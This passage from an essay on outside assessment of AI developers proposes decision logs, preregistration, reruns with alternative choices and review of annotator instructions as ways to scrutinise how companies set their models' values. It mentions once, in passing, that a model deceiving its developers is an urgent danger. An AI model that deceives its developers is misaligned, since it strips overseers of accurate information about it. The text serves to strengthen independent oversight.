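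According to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This condition could matter particularly for choices about values. If a team dropped a group of annotators two years ago and nobody wrote down why, the people who were there may be the only source. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but with a written record, assessors would depend less on the company's permission.

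OpenAI also influenced the agenda in advance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for it to fix problems before publication. Many safety researchers told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had pledged employee-level access, which Transluce says it isn't getting. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them.

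Claims of objectivity are not to blame for the assessments' narrow scope. Both companies openly say they chose their models' values, and a model that deceives its developers is an urgent danger whatever those values are. Still, assessors who look only for departures from a company's intentions have to take those intentions as given, and no one else with comparable access currently has the job of questioning them.

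### Logs, reruns and annotators' instructions

The simplest remedy is a log of design choices. For each decision, the developer would record the options it considered, why it chose one, who decided, and what it knew at the time. A developer that dropped inconsistent annotators, for example, would record the cutoff, why it wasn't looser, and whether the remaining ratings were stricter, as they were in the data that Ghafouri and colleagues studied.

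Log entries are most useful when written before the results come in, because people can invent good reasons afterwards. Many experimenters already work this way. Chang and colleagues preregistered all 21 of their experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. A developer could similarly record how it will combine annotators' answers before it knows which rule gives the more attractive model. Developers will often need to change their plans, and penalizing every change would encourage vague entries, so a dated explanation of each change should be enough.

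People can't log a choice they didn't notice making. The researchers in the route example who left out schools without noticing would not have recorded the omission. A log also can't show how much a choice matters, and the important choices may be hard to find in a list of hundreds.

Rerunning the pipeline with different choices, as Ali and colleagues did with small open models, tests how much those choices matter. With eight decisions and two options for each, testing every combination would take 256 training runs. Changing one decision at a time would take nine, including the original, but would miss cases where one choice alters the effect of another.

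Even nine runs of a frontier model would be extremely expensive. Developers could use smaller models, but might then underestimate effects that grow with size. They could also retrain only the reward model and not the assistant. That is much cheaper, but they would have to compare which answers the reward models pick, because accuracy alone may not reveal damage.

A company that chooses the alternatives for reruns could pick ones that make little difference, so outside assessors should be able to name at least some of them. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Reruns would be repeatable, but they can show only which choices matter, not which option is right.

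Reviewing annotators' instructions takes far less work than retraining a model. A reviewer can read them in an afternoon and compare them with the company's public account, which would expose much of what Coyne calls misattribution. The reviewer should also see the test that applicants had to pass and any corrections that annotators received, because these can require particular answers even when the instructions are neutral.

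In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne cites a considerable literature showing that tiny differences in a question's wording can substantially change how people respond. Reviewers therefore can't tell how instructions affect annotators' answers just by reading them. A reviewer who doubts an instruction could give two versions of it to small groups of annotators and compare their labels, without training a model.

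Companies may object that publishing the instructions would help people manipulate their systems or reveal commercial secrets. Some of that is probably true, but companies could still show the instructions to METR or Transluce, whose staff already see more sensitive material. Assessors could reasonably start with the instructions and the log, which take little effort to provide, and request reruns only for decisions they have reason to dispute. For instance, if a company had dropped a tenth of its annotators for giving unexpected answers, an assessor could ask it to train one reward model with those annotators' answers included.
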